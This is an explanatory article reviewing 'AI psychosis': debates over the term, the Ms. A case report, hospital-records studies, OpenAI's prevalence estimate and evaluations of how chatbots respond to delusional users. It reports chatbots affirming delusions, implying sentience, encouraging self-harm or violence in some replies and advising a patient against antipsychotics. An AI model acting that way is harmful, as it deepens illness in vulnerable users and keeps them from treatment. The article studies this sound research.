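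John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, objected in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that people now use the label for any case that involves AI. Someone who was already developing schizophrenia and decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers gets the same label as someone who might have stayed well without a chatbot. Torous worries that this drowns out the stories of people for whom AI-induced psychosis may be real.

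The term isn't a diagnosis either, as Stanford psychologist Ashleigh Golden said in a *Washington Post* explainer that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also ran, though she thought people had coined it in response to a real and worrying pattern. Without agreed criteria, two hospitals can count different things under the same name. Ms. A's doctors discharged her with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis", so a search of hospital records by diagnosis alone would not show that a chatbot was involved.

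James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, objects to the word "psychosis" in "AI psychosis." He told Hart that psychosis usually means a cluster of symptoms, including hallucinations and disordered thinking, and that these cases mostly involve delusions. In September he proposed "AI delusional disorder" to *WIRED*. O'Toole (2025) passed his suggestion on to a mailing list for people who study American English, in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*.

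Pierre agrees about the symptoms but disagrees about whether to call them psychosis. He told PBS that either hallucinations or delusions alone can count as psychosis. MacCabe's alternative term would give a doctor a better idea of what to expect. But it still begins with "AI", which suggests a cause, and "disorder" makes it sound even more like an official diagnosis. It also fits poorly with patients who are manic, as several of the reported patients seem to have been.

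"AI-associated psychosis" avoids most of these problems, but it is longer and less catchy, and editors have mostly not used it. López González explained Pierre's preference in a UCSF news feature that had "AI psychosis" in its title. National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* used the popular term but defined it almost as Pierre would, as new or deepened delusions associated with heavy chatbot use. In October 2026, Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* still used "AI-induced psychosis" in its summary of a hospital records study, which found the problem rare overall. Headlines can also understate AI's possible role. UCSF Magazine answered "Can AI Cause Psychosis?" with "Probably not", although Sarma was less definite in the interview below it.

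### Judging a case from a reporter's description

Pierre could learn a good deal from the material Futurism showed him in June about the beliefs it described. The man with the construction project was certain of his mission, which was about himself, and thought about little else. That looks like delusion by the measures Pierre had used for years. The chats were better evidence of what ChatGPT had written than anyone's memory.

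Pierre had much less evidence about why the man fell ill. The man's wife said he had no earlier illness, but she might not have known about something such as a bad episode at college or an uncle with schizophrenia. Sleeplessness and grand ideas are also signs of mania. Futurism reported that the philosophical chats came before the lost sleep, but families piecing together a crisis afterwards can easily get the order wrong. A psychiatrist seeing the man in person could examine him, test for drugs and ask his parents about the family's history.

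Another man in the article had managed schizophrenia with medication for years before he began a romance with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. In the logs, Copilot told him it loved him, agreed to stay up late and affirmed his delusions. These replies are strong evidence that Copilot encouraged him to go without sleep. But he had also stopped taking his medication, which can cause a relapse by itself, and the article does not date these changes precisely enough to separate their effects.

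The way reporters find cases also favours one explanation. Futurism asked readers to write in if they or a loved one had struggled with their mental health after using a chatbot, so people whose psychosis had nothing to do with a chatbot had no reason to reply.

After reading the news, Torous expected a wave of patients that never came. He said people weren't arriving at hospital saying "AI caused this". But few patients would say that during an episode. MacCabe told Hart that people with delusions think they are reality, so a man who believes he has awakened a sentient machine is unlikely to report it as a problem. Sakata now asks new patients about their use of AI, which may partly explain why he has found fifteen such patients.

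## The case report, its critics and the patient data of 2026

Pierre and three UCSF colleagues published the case of Ms. A in *Innovations in Clinical Neuroscience* in late 2025. They had her medical history and her chat logs, and reporters rarely get both.

Ms. A was 26, worked in medicine and had never been psychotic or manic. She had been diagnosed with depression, generalized anxiety disorder and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. According to Pierre and colleagues, she had worked extensively with large language models and understood them well, but had no experience with chatbots.

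She began using GPT-4o after a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call. She asked it routine questions, but she also wanted to know whether her brother, a software engineer, had left an AI copy of himself for her to discover. He had been dead for three years. During another sleepless night, she gave ChatGPT more details about him, pressed it to "unlock" information and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy".

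Some of ChatGPT's replies warned that it could never replace her real brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of traces he had left online, and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging that would let her build an AI that sounded like him. As she grew more convinced, it reassured her: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

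Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and jumping between ideas. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions went away completely on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted both her earlier drugs. Ms. A went back to ChatGPT, named it "Alfred" after Batman's butler, and used it for therapy and long conversations about a possible relationship. By then her account had switched to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, short of sleep from air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also thought ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking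 over her phone. She spent three days in hospital, recovered on cariprazine and planned to use ChatGPT only for work.

### What the case can establish

The chat logs are the main evidence that ChatGPT contributed to her delusions. Pierre and colleagues concluded from them that it had "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming the delusions before the first admission. Against this, they listed her mood disorder, the stimulant, her lack of sleep and what she described as a longstanding tendency to magical thinking. They also noted that the second episode arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which would fit a role "more coincidental than causal".

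In the first episode, Ms. A herself seems to have come up with the idea that her brother had left something for her to find, and she was already badly short of sleep when she raised it. The logs therefore show ChatGPT building on a strange idea, and perhaps turning an exhausted, grieving woman's hope into a conviction, but they don't show that it gave her the idea.

When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a side effect, they check whether the symptoms return when the patient takes it again. Augustin and colleagues say the case shows a relapse when Ms. A went back to the chatbot after stopping her antipsychotic, which makes it sound like this kind of test, but it was a poor one because she had also restarted the stimulant and lost sleep. The chatbot had also become less compliant, so if anything the relapse suggests that she could become psychotic without much encouragement, although the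 first episode may have made the same delusion easier to fall back into.

A single case can show that someone with no earlier psychosis developed delusions during heavy chatbot use and that the chatbot encouraged them, but not whether she would otherwise have stayed well or how often this happens. Ms. A had earlier diagnoses and doesn't clearly fit Pierre's category of AI-induced psychosis, so "associated", the word in the report's title, is the right one for her case.

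A British case is similar but has a more obvious cause. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties who took magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a party-like event, then slept about five hours over six nights. GPT-4o's replies affirmed his "spiritual awakening" and played down the possibility of mania. In the emergency department he refused the antipsychotic olanzapine, partly on the chatbot's advice. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. But a chatbot can still do harm by putting a patient off treatment, even if it didn't cause the illness.

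In autumn 2026, UCSF Magazine summed up the view of Pierre's co-author Karthik Sarma on whether AI causes psychosis as "probably not". Sarma also suggested that some people would have had an episode anyway, but that a chatbot made it worse or brought it on sooner. Bringing an episode on sooner is also a kind of causation, because someone who becomes ill at 26 instead of 30 loses four healthy years.

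### Jutla's letter and Pierre's reply

Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, responded to the case report in a letter to the journal in early 2026. He accepted much of its account of how chatbots could encourage delusions but objected to treating deification as the user's misunderstanding.

Jutla argued that companies invite this, and that a user who trusts a chatbot like an oracle will keep paying for it. The companies chose a typed-conversation interface although the ELIZA effect was well known, and they sell the product as "AI", which recalls film and television characters such as Data in *Star Trek*. ChatGPT's logo resembles a mandala, and Claude and Gemini have stylized stars. OpenAI's Sam Altman has likened ChatGPT to a PhD-level expert in any subject, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has predicted models smarter than Nobel Prize winners.

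Jutla therefore thought that emphasizing AI literacy shifted responsibility from makers to users. He compared this to the gambling industry's success in directing research and policy towards problem gamblers and away from its own practices. His best example was Ms. A, who knew about language models.

She is a good but limited example. She was new to chatbots and had hardly slept, so her case is weak evidence about whether teaching people how chatbots fail would help a rested user. She is also an odd example of deification, because she named ChatGPT after a butler and talked about manipulating it. Her behaviour fits immersion much better.

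Pierre agreed in his published reply that users' habits were only half the problem. He wanted chatbots that were less sycophantic, recognised signs of mental illness, carried stronger warnings and gave therapeutic responses when needed. He added tobacco and guns to Jutla's comparison with gambling, and still held that makers and consumers share responsibility. But he doubted that the companies would act. Industries like gambling, tobacco and guns have often made safety changes only after regulation or lawsuits, and the US administration opposed regulating AI. The backlash against GPT-5 also suggested that safer products might be less popular.

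So the two men largely agree about what companies should do. Pierre did not answer the point about Ms. A's expertise. Instead, he returned to the usual subject of his blog, calling AI-associated psychosis a "canary in the coal mine" for chatbots that spread conspiracy theories, science denial and propaganda. He expected the use of chatbots in information warfare to become a much greater danger than psychosis, and one that neither consumers nor chatbot makers could control. A case of psychosis is weak evidence for this forecast, because persuading healthy people of a political falsehood is a different process.

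### Counting patients

Pierre and colleagues had predicted that further cases would make it possible to estimate how common the problem is. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues published an estimate in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, October 2026), using the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They searched notes from December 2022 to mid-April 2026 for AI-related keywords and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes and discarded incidental matches.

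That left 73 patients. Seventeen had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. In the remaining 28, chatbot use had worsened psychosis. Bergson and colleagues called this "AI psychosis". These 28 made up 0.013% of all the patients, or about one in 7,700.

According to Psychiatric News, clinicians at Vanderbilt began the search after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions. John Torous had seen no such wave in Boston. The Vanderbilt clinicians found 28 cases in more than three years at a large hospital system, which is compatible with both impressions.

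The true number is probably higher, because the search could find a patient only if somebody mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. The 215,712 patients also included people receiving mental health care for reasons other than psychosis, so the rate among patients with psychosis must be higher than 0.013%.

The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and had been the object of a delusion in six. They classed it as a catalyst for new symptoms in only three. This supports Pierre's view that chatbots worsen psychosis much more often than they induce it. However, the categories have not been clinically validated, and the raters agreed on them 83% of the time.

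Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the neutral group and 29% of those with delusions about AI. Many of the 17 may still have had earlier psychiatric problems, because 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication, which means at least 14 of the 17 did. Some of them, though, may have first taken it during that episode.

Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. That is plausible, and chatbots readily offer answers. But some of the difference may come from how clinicians keep records. Doctors probably ask more questions when someone first becomes psychotic, whereas a long-term patient's file has years of notes, which might mention that the patient asked a chatbot for a recipe.

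Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared in the notes after OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o in May 2024. This timing suggests the model may have contributed, but chatbots also became far more popular over the same period, and doctors heard more about the problem. Bergson and colleagues say their study's design cannot establish causation.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar review, co-written by Østergaard, of psychiatric notes in Denmark. The review found 38 patients with documented harm from chatbot use, most commonly delusions, suicidality and self-harm. Its total isn't comparable with Vanderbilt's 28 because it counted several kinds of harm. It does show that psychiatric services outside the United States also see such patients, and that a study limited to psychosis would miss some of the people affected.

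### OpenAI's half a million users

In October 2025, OpenAI published a far larger estimate of possible psychosis or mania, at 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or 560,000 people.

The estimate comes from automated analysis of conversations, and people who were already ill could account for all of it. If three users in a thousand had a psychotic disorder before they first opened ChatGPT, that would be 2.4 million people. Fewer than a quarter of them would have to show signs in a given week to produce the whole estimate.

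False alarms could also make up much of the total, because the condition is so rare among users. If the software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, false alarms would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000. But the number over a year could be higher, because the software may miss people who never mention their delusions to ChatGPT, and different people will become ill from one week to the next.

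To estimate ChatGPT's effect, OpenAI would need to compare new signs of psychosis among similar users of more and less sycophantic models. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimate, but the similarity means little because theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of ordinary users in one week.

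### Inside the conversations

Hospital notes rarely record what a chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines logs from 19 users, many of them recruited through a support group. The team defined 28 kinds of message and used a language model to label the logs. In a hand-checked sample of 560, the model's labels matched the human majority 78% of the time.

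The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages, and implied that they were sentient in 21%. Conversations tended to last more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56% of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. They encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of cases and discouraged violence in a sixth, although another passage in the paper gives the rate of encouragement as 17%.

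These results fit two of Pierre's three suspected factors fairly well. Sycophancy was pervasive, though the researchers define it broadly enough to include summarising what the user has just said, as a good listener would. Some users were also clearly immersed, exchanging tens of thousands of messages within months.

The evidence for deification is weaker. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient, and many loved it, but by deification Pierre means treating it as a superhuman authority. One user wrote "I'm the literal god of realness", which deifies the user, not the chatbot.

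Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, and had few details about diagnoses. Sarma's group at UCSF is inviting psychiatric patients to share their chat logs and will compare the logs with what the patients' clinicians know about their mental health.

### How newer chatbots respond

Jutla has also helped test the products he criticised. With Elaine Shen and others, he compared ChatGPT's responses to 79 prompts expressing psychotic symptoms and 79 similar prompts without them. In one of the psychotic prompts, the user said that a "cosmic council" had appointed him to guide humanity. ChatGPT described this as an incredible and profound calling and suggested priorities.

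According to a summary by the psychiatrist David Gratzer, the odds that a response would be rated less appropriate were about 26 times higher for psychotic prompts with the free version of ChatGPT, and 8.5 times higher with GPT-5. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* adds that most people use the free version, and that people at risk of psychosis may be disproportionately poor.

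Single prompts can't show what happens as a conversation develops. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another language model playing the user. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much severity-weighted harmful behaviour as GPT-5. GPT-5 still flattered the user and rarely pushed back.

They also found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API, the connection that programmers and most researchers use, as in the interface. When they tested the same API model two months apart, its behaviour reversed. Results for a named model may therefore not describe what the public is using, or will be using a few months later.

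In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user gradually developing psychosis. He began with stress and questions about online privacy, and by the tenth day he was asking whether coordinated efforts were targeting people like him. GPT-4o first treated the problem as a possible illness on day 22, and four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never did.

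GPT-5.1 Instant did so on day 7, but during the month it never advised the user to step away from the chatbot, which is Pierre's first recommendation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that advice on 28 of the 30 days, starting on day 3, when the user had slept badly and felt watched through his devices. Sterna and colleagues thought this was too early. A real user might move to a more agreeable chatbot, but their fixed script couldn't test that.

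The most realistic test, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), took excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 users' real conversations and had newer models write the next reply at each point. In the original excerpts, 86% of replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming sentience. The researchers had chosen those excerpts because they were bad, so almost any new reply would look better. When GPT-4o answered again, its rate fell to 50%. That is the fairer baseline, and GPT-5.4 still did much better, at 16%.

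Progress varied between companies and models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 64%, worse than the smaller Flash-Lite's. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in only 63% of the relevant replies, though this was higher than the 25% in the original conversations.

Longer conversations made several behaviours worse. Adding 100 earlier messages had no clear effect on sycophancy, but it raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and expressions of attachment by about six, even after the researchers accounted for similar behaviour in the chatbot's previous replies. With 350 extra messages, failures to discourage self-harm in suicidal users rose from 30% to 41%. Because the users' words stayed the same and only the amount of preceding conversation changed, these results give Pierre's warning about immersion some support that does not depend on the user's vulnerability. Tests with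 20-message excerpts probably underestimate how badly a chatbot will respond at the end of a night like Ms. A's.
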